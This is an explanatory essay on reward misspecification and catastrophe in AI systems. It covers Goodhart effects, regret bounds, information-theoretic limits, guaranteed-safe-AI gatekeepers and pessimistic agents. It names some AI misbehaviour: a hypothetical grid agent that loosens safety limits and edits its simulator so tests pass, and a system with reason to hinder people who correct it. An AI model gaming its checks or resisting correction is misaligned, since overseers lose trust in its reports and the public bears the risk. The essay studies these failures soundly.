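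| Setting | True score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Suppose all four settings are equally likely at first, which gives an expected true score of 0.5. A Boltzmann optimiser of power 1 raises the probability of a crash from 25 to 31 per cent and lowers the expected true score slightly, to 0.49. At power 10, the probability of a crash is 70 per cent and the expected true score is 0.26. At power 50, the probability of a crash exceeds 99 per cent. A weak optimiser does little damage with this score, so testing one might not reveal the mistake.

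They define a catastrophe relative to a threshold, η, between the lowest and highest true scores. A learned score is η-catastrophic if the expected true score ends up at or below η as the power grows without limit, whatever the starting probabilities and whichever optimiser is used. If η is the lowest true score, they call the learned score catastrophic. The definition is demanding in one way, because a score that leads to disaster with only some optimisers doesn't count. But "catastrophic" here means only the worst outcome in the model, which could be as serious as a train crash or as minor as a bad dinner.

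In the finite version of the model, there are *N* outcomes, and scores run from 0 for the worst imaginable to 1 for the best imaginable. The developers can guarantee that the learned score is wrong for at most a fraction β of the outcomes. If the true scores aren't all the same and no outcome is perfect, a catastrophic score can pass the test exactly when

β ≥ 1/*N*

A single mistake is therefore enough to make a score catastrophic. An example is the true score with the value of the worst outcome changed to 1, as in the railway table. Only a test that allows no mistakes excludes every catastrophic score. A junction with 20 switches has more than a million settings, so a test that allowed even one error in a million could let a catastrophic score through.

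A learned score must make more mistakes to be catastrophic when some outcomes are perfect. If people give a score of 1 to *P* outcomes, and the true score takes at least three different values, a catastrophic score must be wrong about all *P* of them and about the worst outcome. The condition becomes β ≥ (*P* + 1)/*N*. If both trains going straight were worth 1, the learned score would have to be wrong about two of the four outcomes to be catastrophic.

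In the continuous version, the world has a fixed number of quantities that can vary smoothly, such as the positions of atoms in a box. Developers test the learned score on random outcomes and require that errors above a small size are rare. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic score can pass however strictly developers define "small" and "rare", provided neither means zero. Their proof builds the learned score by adding a narrow spike to the true score at the worst outcome, which makes that outcome score highest. The spike can always be made narrow enough that random tests rarely hit it.

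In a world with many dimensions, such a spike needn't be very narrow to be hard to find by chance. A region that covers a tenth of the range in each of ten dimensions takes up only one ten-billionth of the whole space. Random tests would almost never reach it, but a planner that searches for the highest score would be looking for regions like this.

In the last version, the system has learned to value every attribute that people value and may be wrong only about how to trade them off. An η-catastrophic score is then possible exactly when some state on the Pareto frontier has a true score of η or less. The Pareto frontier is the set of states in which no attribute can increase unless another decreases. In the paper's example, a system that runs a restaurant values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but it might still give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

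On the recommendation website, wrong weights can do more harm than missing attributes. Suppose the learned score includes all four attributes but counts revenue ten times as much as each of the others. Maximising it gives 9.85 for revenue and 0.99 for each other attribute, a true score of 12.8. This is worse than the 14.1 from leaving out two attributes altogether. Including every attribute still provides some protection, because the worst state on this frontier, which puts everything into one attribute, has a true score of 10, whereas a score that omitted all four could lead to 0.

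These theorems prove that catastrophic scores can pass the tests, but they don't show that training would produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and they expect the most natural scores that pass a strict test to be well aligned with people's values. Estimating the danger requires knowing how likely training is to produce each possible score. Training may favour simple scores, but simplicity again depends on the language used to describe them. The theorems are therefore a strong argument against treating a good test result as proof of safety, but they give little reason to expect disaster.

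### Are small differences dangerous?

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that the boredom example shows only what happens when somebody removes a whole component of human values. She thinks it is little evidence about smaller errors, which are more likely when a system learns from a large amount of data. In her analogy, a face without a nose looks nothing like a normal one, but image generators almost never leave out the nose. A person trying to write down human values might leave out boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose.

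The website example supports her distinction. If the learned score counts revenue one and a half times as much as each of the other attributes, maximising it gives a true score of 19.6 out of 20. Halving the weight on well-being gives 19.4. In this model, moderate errors in the weights lower the true score very little, while omissions and extreme weights lower it a lot.

However, the comparison with faces is imperfect, because an image generator produces pictures typical of the faces it has seen, while a planner does something closer to searching all possible pictures for the one that a face recogniser scores highest. That picture could be one of the altered ones that fool even good recognisers, so a low average error isn't enough reason to trust a planner. Grace also doubts that useful AI systems will search so thoroughly, which partly answers this objection. A system could tidy a house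 reliably by following many learned habits, without looking for strange new ways to make it tidier.

Grace also points out that people's values differ, and probably would even after long reflection. She argues that if a system's values fall within the human range, a future shaped by them should be no worse on average than one shaped by some other person's values. Whether AI is dangerous then depends on how close its values are to ours and how close they need to be, and nobody knows either.

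A passage in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x risk from variance in human values* suggests that the differences between people's values may be less reassuring than this. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. In everyday life the two groups would agree about most things. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. If small differences have such large effects under extreme optimisation, people have reason to fear each other's values too. Grace's comparison is still correct, but it reassures only someone who would let a randomly chosen person's values determine the whole future.

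### What happens in training

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton observed the Goodhart effect in language models from the GPT-3 family. Having people judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they used one large reward model in place of the true score. They trained smaller reward models to predict its scores, then either selected answers that the smaller models scored highly or trained a language model to produce them. As the optimisation continued, the true score, as measured by the large model, rose, levelled off and then fell while the learned score kept rising, as happened on the website.

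They could see where the true score began to fall because they had a stand-in for it. Developers who are trying to satisfy real people usually have no such stand-in. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate this point in advance, and that some error is unavoidable. Even with a perfectly specified objective, a network is too small to represent the ideal solution exactly, the training data are limited, and training stops before it reaches the best possible result. They conclude that developers need to limit how far they optimise general-purpose AI systems. Their argument that errors are unavoidable is sound. Not knowing where the breaking point lies is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that any particular system is close to failure.

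Some errors can even improve training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse policy gradient training, the usual method for adjusting a language model to earn more reward. In their simplified model, the training pushes an answer up in proportion to

(probability of the answer) × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose a chatbot gives the best answer to a question with probability 0.001, a mediocre answer with probability 0.3, and bad answers the rest of the time. The rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1, which average −0.458. Training pushes the chatbot towards each answer by the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. This push is 0.3 × 1.258 = 0.377 for the mediocre answer but only 0.001 × 1.458 = 0.0015 for the best one. The chatbot therefore learns to give the mediocre answer and may keep giving it for a very long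 time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the average falls to −0.998. The push is then 0.002 for the best answer and slightly negative for the mediocre one, so the chatbot moves straight towards the best answer.

Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved in this way can be arbitrarily long. The proof assumes a very simple type of model, exact calculations and a single question, but they found a similar effect in a real language model that had to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving partial credit could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only fully correct answers could teach it both.

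This is consistent with the Goodhart effect, because the helpful error lowers the score of a mediocre answer, and Shang and colleagues agree that giving a bad answer the highest score is harmful. They also prove that errors on answers the model almost never gives have little effect, so training may never find a narrow spike in the score. But for this guarantee to hold over longer training, those answers must be exponentially rarer. The guarantee also doesn't protect a planner that compares outcomes by their scores alone, which can choose an outcome however unlikely it was to begin with.

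Their experiments also show that it is hard to tell a good reward model from a bad one. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, again using a separate reward model as the true score. Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it ranks answers correctly. The rank correlation between this accuracy and the improvement in the true score was below 0.4 and sometimes negative. A correlation of 1 would mean that more accurate reward models always gave better results. A measure that ignores errors the theory considers harmless usually did better, but its correlation also stayed below 0.4. A developer who picks the most accurate reward model may therefore not get the best chatbot.

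## What would make the scores good enough to avoid catastrophe?

Every learned score will contain errors, so a developer needs to know which errors a planner can tolerate. Training usually aims for a low average error, but a planner can still choose a disaster when the average error is almost zero.

### Comparing the standards

Suppose a planner can bring about any one of 1,000 outcomes with certainty, each with a true score from 0 to 100. The best outcome scores 95, one disaster scores 0, and the other 998 are spread evenly between 30 and 95. An outcome counts as catastrophic if its true score is below 20, so only the disaster does.

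The planner might have one of three learned scores. A "near-perfect" score is correct for 999 outcomes but gives the disaster 100. A "rough" score can be off for every outcome, by up to 20 points each. A "reversed" score gives the best outcome 100 and ranks all the others backwards, so the disaster comes second with 95.

| Learned score | Average error | Largest error | Pairs in the right order | True score of the planner's choice |
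|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-perfect | 0.1 | 100 | 99.8% | 0 |
| Rough | up to 20 | 20 | depends on the errors | at least 55 |
| Reversed | about 39 | 95 | 0.2% | 95 |

Average error and ranking agreement are poor guides to whether the scores are good enough, because they count every outcome equally while the planner pursues only the one with the highest score.

A limit on the largest error does give a guarantee. Call the limit *e*. The chosen outcome's true score is at most *e* below its learned score. Its learned score is at least as high as the best outcome's, or the planner would not have chosen it. And the best outcome's learned score is at most *e* below its true score. Therefore

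true score of the choice ≥ true score of the best outcome − 2*e*

The planner can lose at most twice the error limit, *e*, because one error can lower the best outcome's score while another raises the score of a worse one. If *e* is 20, an outcome worth 95 could be scored at 75 while an outcome worth 56 is scored at 76. The planner would then pick the second outcome and lose 39 points, just under the maximum of 40.

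That loss is the regret, and even when it is limited, the result can be catastrophic if the best reachable outcome is poor. Losing 40 points from 95 leaves 55, but losing 40 from 50 leaves 10, which is catastrophic. A score with errors of up to *e* is sure to avoid catastrophe only if the best reachable outcome is worth at least the catastrophe threshold plus 2*e*, which here is 60.

The weakest standard for avoiding catastrophe is that at least one reachable safe outcome has a higher learned score than every reachable catastrophic one. A planner that picks the reachable outcome with the highest score then can't pick a catastrophe, however wrong the other scores are. For example, giving 1 to leaving everything alone and 0 to every other outcome would meet this standard if leaving everything alone is safe, but such a scoring would have little practical use.

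This standard needs correcting when plans are risky. Suppose the planner can be certain of a safe outcome with a learned score of 60, and the disaster has a learned score of 50. A plan with a 90 per cent chance of an outcome scored 95 and a 10 per cent chance of the disaster has an expected score of 90.5, so the planner chooses it even though the safe outcome outscores the disaster. The standard should instead require some plan with an acceptable risk of catastrophe to outscore every plan with an unacceptable risk. The limit on the largest error has the same weakness. It guarantees an expected true score of at least 55, but a plan with a 58 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 42 per cent chance of the disaster meets that threshold.

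### What the planner can reach

A weak planner may be safe with the near-perfect score. If it can reach only ten of the 1,000 outcomes, chosen at random, there is a 1 per cent chance that the disaster is among them. If it can reach 500, the chance is 50 per cent, and if it can reach them all, it chooses the disaster. The score is the same in each case, so, as with the railway junction, we can learn little about a stronger planner from tests with a weak one.

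But some faulty scores become less dangerous as a planner gains power. With the reversed score, a planner that can reach every outcome chooses the best one, while a planner that can reach every outcome except the best chooses the disaster. So a developer can call a score adequate only for a stated set of reachable outcomes, and a system that invents new technology keeps expanding what it can reach.

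Researchers have proved similar guarantees for systems that take many actions in a row. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) defines a distance between two scores and proves that the regret from using one in place of the other shrinks to zero as the distance does. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) proves a bound of the same kind for a newer distance. These results confirm that a score needn't be perfect. But to use them as a safety test, a developer would need to measure the distance to the true score, and nobody has the true score for human values.

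Developers can measure the error only on their own data. Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, warn that a score with a small error on those data can still lead to a large regret. In the worked example, an average error of 0.1 over 1,000 outcomes allows a total error of 100, all of which can fall on one outcome. To guarantee a regret of at most 40 from the average alone, a developer would need to reduce the average error to 0.04, or to 0.00004 with a million outcomes. A low enough average error does limit regret, but it has to be lower when the planner can choose from more outcomes.

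### How much a designer would have to tell the system

The fragility theorems in the last section prove that a catastrophic score can pass a strict test. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the stronger claim that virtually any fixed score on outcomes leads to catastrophe once the agent pursuing it is capable enough, unless the designer supplies more information than is practical.

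In their model, the designer gives the agent a learned score, the agent finds out how its environment works, and it then carries out the plan with the highest expected learned score. They set the threshold for catastrophe between two baselines:

- The contemporary value is the best average true score available to an agent that knows nothing about its environment or about what people want. A humanoid robot run by an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless.
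- The primordial value is the best average true score that results when a highly capable agent maximises a score that contains no information about what people want. Such a robot might rearrange the whole world to suit an arbitrary formula.

The primordial value is assumed to be close to zero, and the contemporary value well above it. Catastrophe, on this definition, results from the agent's competence. An agent that deliberately worked against people would cause an even worse outcome.

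Marklund and colleagues give the example of an agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so the code still passes. Both changes raise its score and make a catastrophic blackout more likely. A designer who notices this fault can correct it, but Marklund and colleagues argue there are too many possible faults to find and exclude in advance.

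Their main theorem gives the least information, in bits, that a score must contain about people's wishes if the agent's average result is to reach the threshold *T*:

information ≥ (1/*p*) × [*T* log₂(*T*/*q*) + (1 − *T*) log₂((1 − *T*)/(1 − *q*))]

Here *q* is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. Each outcome has a probability that a capable agent would succeed in bringing it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The highest of these probabilities is *p*.

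The factor 1/*p* arises because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. Suppose outcomes fall into 1,000 groups and the agent will be able to reach only one group. The score has to put a safe outcome at the top of every group, in case that is the one the agent can reach. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, picking out a safe one takes about 10 bits for each group, so covering all the groups takes about 10,000 bits.

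As an example with invented numbers, let *T* be 0.5, *q* be 0.001 and *p* be one in a million. The expression in brackets comes to about 4 bits, and the total to about 4 million bits. Each answer to "Which of these two is better?" supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 million answers. That is a lot of work, but a large company could pay for it.

Marklund and colleagues have far larger numbers in mind. For a coding agent, an outcome is a whole future history of requests, data and logs. Specifying one might take terabytes, and they suggest the designer might need millions or billions of them. But the theorem counts only the information needed to tell safe histories from unsafe ones, which may be much less than it takes to write one out. The amount needed depends on how rare safe histories are, which they don't measure.

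One of the theorem's two demanding conditions is that the true scores of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one explosion is bad learns nothing about an almost identical one. A second theorem relaxes this condition by grouping outcomes into cells that share a score, and *p* becomes the highest probability of reaching a cell. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together, so a cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome.

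This is the least convincing step. A cell such as "people go on living much as they do now" would contain a huge number of histories, and an agent could reach it in almost any environment by doing very little. If *p* is close to 1, the 4 million bits in the example shrink to 4. Marklund and colleagues claim that their results apply to any objective that today's industrial methods produce, but developers train reward models to generalise from one case to similar ones. The theorem is a good argument against a score that has to be taught outcome by outcome. It is still an open question how far the theorem applies to a score that generalises well, and the paper leaves a fuller treatment of generalisation to later work.

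The other condition is that the range of possible outcomes carries no information about what people want. This is doubtful too. People have spent thousands of years shaping the world to suit themselves, so the outcomes that are easy to reach from today's world are much better for them than a random arrangement of matter. This objection is weaker for an agent powerful enough to bring about almost any outcome.

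### Why limited capability can help

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. The agent starts with a random choice among the policies that looked best before any information was available. It then shifts towards policies with higher learned scores, but incurs a penalty for moving away from that random choice. A number λ sets how strongly it optimises. However little information the designer can supply, some learned score and some value of λ let the agent do better on average than the contemporary value, provided that policies which looked equally good sometimes differ in how good they actually are.

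Suppose 1,000 policies look equally good at first. In fact 500 lead to a true score of 45, another 499 lead to 55, and one leads to a disaster worth 0. The learned score rates them 0, 1 and 2 respectively, so it is right about everything except the disaster. The penalty makes the agent a Boltzmann optimiser, like the one in the last section, with λ as its power. This gives the following results:

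| λ | Average true score | Probability of the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.9 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 52.1 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 53.1 | 1.3% |
| 4 | 49.5 | 9.7% |
| 10 | 1.2 | 97.8% |

Moderate optimisation does better on average than either none or a great deal. The theorem proves that a good setting exists but doesn't locate it, and in the example a designer who sets λ to 4 instead of 2 loses the whole gain. The theorem also covers only the average outcome. At the best setting in the table, the disaster is 13 times as likely as with no optimisation, so anyone whose main aim is to avoid it should leave λ at 0.

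All of this applies to a score that the designer fixes before the agent starts learning about its environment. An agent that keeps asking people what they want might need much less information at the start.

### Measuring catastrophe from the world as it is

Regret doesn't measure whether people would have been better off without the system. Fluri and colleagues use a normalised version, which divides the regret by the difference between the best and worst possible results. In the worked example, an outcome worth 55 has a normalised regret of 40/95, or 0.42. That figure is the same whether the world would have been worth 40 without the planner, in which case the planner helped, or 60, in which case it did harm.

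Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, make this criticism and also object to using the worst case as a reference, because only a malicious agent would aim for it. They compare a misaligned AI to people who cut down a rainforest. The people harm the animals as a by-product, and the animals would be much worse off if the people had set out to torture them.

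Marklund and colleagues propose two other reference points. The baseline value is what people get if nobody deploys the system. The orthogonal value is what they get from a course of events unrelated to their wishes. Its exact definition uses the simplest probability distribution over histories, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. This replaces the idea of a capable agent that pursues an arbitrary goal, which Marklund and colleagues now consider a poor basis for a definition because it depends on guesses about what such an agent would achieve.

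They illustrate the orthogonal value with the computer game Minecraft, in which a player has spent a long time building a city out of blocks. The game world has a billion cells, each of which can hold any of 440 kinds of block. A program that fills every cell at random takes only 12 symbols, not counting the standard opening and closing. Running it almost certainly destroys the city. It also almost certainly doesn't produce the city the player would most hate, in which every building looks like a giant spider, because a program would need many more symbols to describe that. The orthogonal value is therefore far below the baseline but well above the worst case.

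A system's performance is then η-catastrophic, for some η between 0 and 1, if

performance ≤ baseline value − η × (baseline value − orthogonal value)

In the example with 1,000 outcomes, if leaving the world alone is worth 60 and the orthogonal value is 0, the threshold of 20 corresponds to an η of two-thirds. The planner with the rough score might end up at 55, which is slightly worse than doing nothing but far from catastrophic.

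The definition makes the threshold much less arbitrary, but somebody still has to choose η, and the choice isn't always obvious. Marklund and colleagues work out the values for a simple world on a 48-by-48 grid. The baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. Of the 7.8, about 4.1 comes from the good position people have already reached and 3.7 from the progress they would go on to make. A system that froze the world in its present state would score 4.1, which is 47 per cent of the way from the baseline value to the orthogonal value. Anyone who counts ruin as catastrophe, but not stagnation, would need to set η higher than that.

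Performance is also an average over all possible outcomes. A system with a 90 per cent chance of reaching 10 in the grid world and a 10 per cent chance of reaching 0 averages 9, which is above the baseline, so it doesn't count as catastrophic for any η. Most people would still want to know about the 10 per cent chance of losing everything, so a usable standard must limit the probability of a catastrophic outcome as well as set a threshold for what counts as one.

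### Checking a few features instead of scoring everything

David Dalrymple, a software engineer who works on mathematical approaches to AI safety, proposed the Open Agency Architecture to set such a limit. People and AI systems together build a formal model of the relevant parts of the world, which human experts must be able to understand. People then agree on a short list of features that a safe future must have, rather than trying to learn a complete desirability score. An AI system searches for a policy that achieves some task, but nobody carries out the policy until a separate program proves, inside the world model, that it will almost certainly preserve every feature on the list. Researchers call this family of approaches guaranteed safe AI, after a 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues.

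The features express coarse preferences. Each is 0 when all is well and negative when something is wrong. Dalrymple hypothesizes that there is an understandable list of features for which values near 0 make an existential catastrophe very unlikely. He compares this to protecting an audience's hearing. A sound engineer who keeps the volume below 80 decibels can be confident that no one's ears will be harmed, without knowing anything about music.

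He hopes to define many of the features through boundaries, such as the one between a person's body and its surroundings. A rule against crossing those boundaries could cover violence and pandemics. It wouldn't help with cancer, which develops inside the boundary, so a system limited to such rules couldn't be used to cure it. He also suggests a minimum of good things, such as everyone having the resources to live at least as well as before.

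This is close to the weakest standard in the worked example. The features have to separate safe plans from catastrophic ones, but they don't need to rank the safe ones. If the disaster violated a feature, the near-perfect score would do no harm, because the check would reject any plan that led to the disaster.

The remaining risk has separate sources:

risk of catastrophe ≤ probability that some feature fails + probability of catastrophe although every feature holds

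Suppose there are ten features and the program proves that each has at most a 0.01 per cent chance of failing. The first term is then at most 0.1 per cent. If the list omits something important, which leaves a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe even when every feature holds, the total is at most 2.1 per cent. Proving limits ten times lower for each feature would reduce this only to 2.01 per cent. Both terms also assume that the world model is right. To allow for doubt about this, Dalrymple wants the model to contain ranges of probabilities. If the chance that a feature fails could be anywhere from 0.01 to 3 per cent, the check has to use 3 per cent.

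Critics doubt that anyone could build such a model. One asked how it would handle a policy that exploits an unknown flaw in a computer. Either the model must include every such flaw, or every computer involved must be formally verified, which would be hard to reconcile with Dalrymple's estimate that the project would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. Another critic thought a useful AI would have to be able to run at least something like a robot factory, and found it implausible that anyone could prove one safe in this way. Methods for verifying neural networks could handle about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022, but methods for checking systems that act over time still worked only in simple environments.

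People may also approve the wrong features, since they are bad at judging formal statements even a few hundred lines long. Dalrymple replies that people's informal judgements are unreliable too, and that societies have reduced harm by writing increasingly precise laws. The comparison is fair, but courts can interpret a law when someone finds a loophole. A program that searches for any policy that satisfies the written features will find loopholes if they exist, and the proof will still succeed because the policy satisfies the features as written.

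Dalrymple argues that if one of his hypotheses is false, people will find out before deployment, and the project will simply fail. This seems right for the proofs, because nobody runs the policy without a proof. It is less clear for the list of features, because an omission might not cause visible trouble until the policy is running.

### The state of that research in 2026

The largest test of these ideas is a British programme called Safeguarded AI. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funder of high-risk research, backs it with £59 million, and Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as power grids. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its proposals.

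The programme has since given up much of this plan. In November 2025 it cancelled a competition for a team to develop specialised AI for the work. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary commercial models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have many of the required abilities. The programme also dropped a second round of funding for applications in physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

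His successor, Nora Ammann, published a new plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. She writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million into tools that let AI agents write mathematical models and proofs, and will apply them first to cybersecurity. There is good evidence that proofs can work there. In an earlier American programme, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Proofs for large systems used to take too much human labour, but AI may change that.

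The plan keeps part of the original idea by including specifications that set an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, which is close to measuring catastrophe from a baseline value. Ammann also points out that as machines take over the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, and lists as an open challenge how the people affected can agree on acceptable risks.

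Success in cybersecurity would show that machines can produce proofs on a large scale. It would be much weaker evidence for Dalrymple's hypothesis about features, because a firewall has a fairly clear specification, whereas nobody has yet written down a list of features for the safety of humanity and shown that the list is sufficient.

### Avoiding catastrophe and reaching a very good future

A score or a list of features could prevent every catastrophe and still lead to a future far worse than people could have had. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) separate the probability of surviving this century from the value of the future if people survive. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. They call a future worth more than 0.5 "mostly great" and one above 0.9 a "eutopia".

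Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is a future they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people live in freedom and great happiness, war has ended, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer. This future would presumably have all of Dalrymple's features. Yet they argue that it could lose most of its possible value through a single mistake that its inhabitants never notice. For example, the inhabitants might treat conscious digital beings as property, or stay in one solar system when they could have filled billions of galaxies with flourishing lives.

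They suggest that the value of a future may be a product of several factors rather than a sum. With five factors that each score 0.8 out of 1, the average is 0.8, but the product is only 0.33. If each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a future at the 75th percentile has a value of 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile has a value of 0.48, about 14 times as much.

They find that few moral views would make a mostly great future easy to reach. If value grows in proportion to well-used resources, a civilisation that fills only the Milky Way gets about one part in 20 billion of the value it could have had. If value has an upper limit, and good and bad things count separately, even a tiny share of bad things in a vast civilisation can cancel most of the good. The remaining views have odd implications, and some of them may favour extinction.

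Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that the conclusion isn't intuitive. By their definition, if common-sense utopia is worth less than 0.5, a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the best future and a 40 per cent chance of extinction is better than common-sense utopia for certain. Many people would take this as a reason to reject any view that rates common-sense utopia so low. Moorhouse and MacAskill answer some of these doubts, but the strength of the argument still depends on how willing the reader is to accept such gambles.

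The gamble matters for the design of an AI system even if they are right. A planner with a perfect score of this kind would take the 60 per cent chance, with zero regret and a 40 per cent risk of killing everyone. Even the true score may not imply a limit on the probability of catastrophe, so that limit has to be a separate requirement.

The two aims also need very different accuracy. In the example with 1,000 outcomes, a planner is sure to stay at or above the catastrophe threshold of 20 if no score is wrong by more than 37.5 points. To be sure of reaching 90 per cent of the best outcome's value, it needs errors of at most 4.75 points. Dalrymple accepts the lower standard only for a limited time. He intends his system to prevent disaster while people work out what they value, and he expects them to need something more like ambitious value learning in the long run. This plan works only if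 the system leaves the larger choices open. One mistake on Moorhouse and MacAskill's list is that the first generation able to fix its values permanently might do so without examining them. A list of features that ruled out violence and disease would not necessarily prevent that.

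## How can a system act safely on scores it cannot fully trust?

A planner normally picks the plan with the highest expected score, even when the score may be wrong. Designers can replace this rule with others that limit the damage from errors. Most of these rules give up some good plans along with the bad ones, and all of them depend on something else designers must trust, such as a list of candidate scores or a record of how people behave.

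### Averaging and the worst case

Giving a system several candidate scores doesn't make it cautious by itself. Suppose it gives one candidate a probability of 0.9 and another a probability of 0.1, and has to choose between two outcomes:

| Outcome | Score on the first candidate | Score on the second candidate | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | −500 | 40 | −500 |
| Y | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

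A planner that averages the candidates chooses X, as it would if X were certain to be worth 40. As with the mistake models, the average is another score to maximise. A planner that compares worst cases chooses Y instead.

Choosing X is reasonable if all the numbers are right. But the probabilities come from the same imperfect learning as the scores, and if the second candidate's probability should have been 0.2, X is worth −20. The Goodhart effect also applies to the average, because a planner that searches many outcomes will tend to find ones whose average is too high.

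A system that is uncertain about what people want has a reason to ask them, as with the sandwich drone, and Stuart Russell has argued that such machines would defer to people for this reason. But the system loses this reason once it expects to learn nothing more from the answer. If its model of people's mistakes is wrong, that may happen while it is still wrong about what they want.

The worst-case rule is too cautious because it ignores probabilities. A system following it would still choose Y if the second candidate had a probability of one in a billion. Almost any plan rates very badly under some conceivable score, so the rule is usable only with a limit on which candidates count.

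### Spreading resources over several values

Stuart Armstrong argues that averaging becomes much safer when the candidate scores have diminishing returns. Suppose a planner has 100 units of resources and gives a probability of 0.9 to the view that only freedom matters and 0.1 to the view that only pleasure does. If every unit adds the same value, it spends everything on freedom. If value grows with the square root of the resources, it instead chooses the amount *x* for freedom that maximises

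0.9 × √*x* + 0.1 × √(100 − *x*)

The best choice is 98.8 units for freedom and 1.2 for pleasure, which is enough for pleasure to reach 11 per cent of its highest possible score. With equal probabilities, the planner would split the resources evenly and each value would reach 71 per cent. This reduces the Goodhart effect because the planner no longer sacrifices all of one value for a tiny gain in another, but a value missing from the list still gets no resources.

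Armstrong doubts that people's values are fully defined, so he thinks some of this uncertainty should be permanent. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, objected that a system that never settled the question could waste enormous resources on values people might have but don't. If only one of 100 candidate sets of values is right, an even split gives it 1 per cent of the resources. That achieves 10 per cent of the possible value if value grows with the square root of resources, but only 1 per cent if it grows in proportion to them.

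Armstrong accepts this known loss to avoid a likely disaster, and he believes human values have diminishing returns. He also gives the example of a score that mixes pleasure with the satisfaction of people's preferences. He argues that the weights could vary widely and the results would all be acceptable, as long as neither weight came close to zero. Dai asked why a weight of 5 per cent wasn't already too close. Dai argued that if pleasure alone or preferences alone turned out to be the correct standard, and the mixture halved the value of the future by that standard, the loss would be as bad as a 50 per cent risk of extinction. Armstrong replied that no single weight is correct, and that people mind losing something they value more than they welcome a gain. He conceded that his definition of "acceptable" was still imprecise.

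Armstrong has the stronger argument if the aim is only to avoid catastrophe and the list contains everything important. But Dai's second objection applies to catastrophes too. If people later worked out what they valued, their values would no longer match the system's fixed mixture, so the system would have a reason to hinder them. People would need a dependable way to shut it down or change it, and Dai suspected that this would be mostly what kept them safe.

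### Pessimistic agents

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) limits the worst-case rule. Its idealised agent has a large collection of world models, each of which predicts the agent's observations and rewards. Two models can predict the same observations but different rewards, so the collection also covers uncertainty about the score.

The agent updates the probability of each model as it learns. It then selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. For each plan, it finds the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts, and it chooses the plan whose lowest expected reward is highest. With β at 0.95, it ignores the least probable models, which together account for roughly 5 per cent of the probability.

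The main result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event, the collection includes a "doom" model that matches the real world exactly until the event occurs and predicts zero reward for ever afterwards. While the event hasn't happened, the doom model's predictions are as accurate as the true model's, so no observation can make it less likely relative to the true model. If β is high enough, the doom model stays among those the agent considers, and any plan that causes the event has a worst case of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that

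probability that the agent never causes the event first ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (*c* × *w*)

Here *w* is the probability that the agent initially gives to the true model, and *c* is the doom model's initial probability divided by *w*. The guarantee covers the agent's whole lifetime. Nobody has to think of the event in advance, as long as the agent's collection of models is rich enough to represent it.

The guarantee can require extreme pessimism. If *w* is 0.01 and *c* is 0.001, the designer must set β to 0.9999999 to be 99 per cent sure of avoiding the event. With β at 0.95, the formula gives a number far below zero, so it guarantees nothing.

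The theorem also treats good and bad events alike. A doom model exists for the first cure of a disease and for the first nuclear accident. If every available plan has a worst case of zero, the agent has no basis for choosing among them, and on its own it might never do anything useful. Cohen and Hutter cite an earlier experiment in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

One solution is to give the agent a mentor, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent hands the decision to the mentor when its own worst-case score is zero, and sometimes when it estimates that the mentor could do much better. Over time it asks less often, and in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and can do better. In one example, the mentor picks heads or tails at random although heads pays twice as much, and the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

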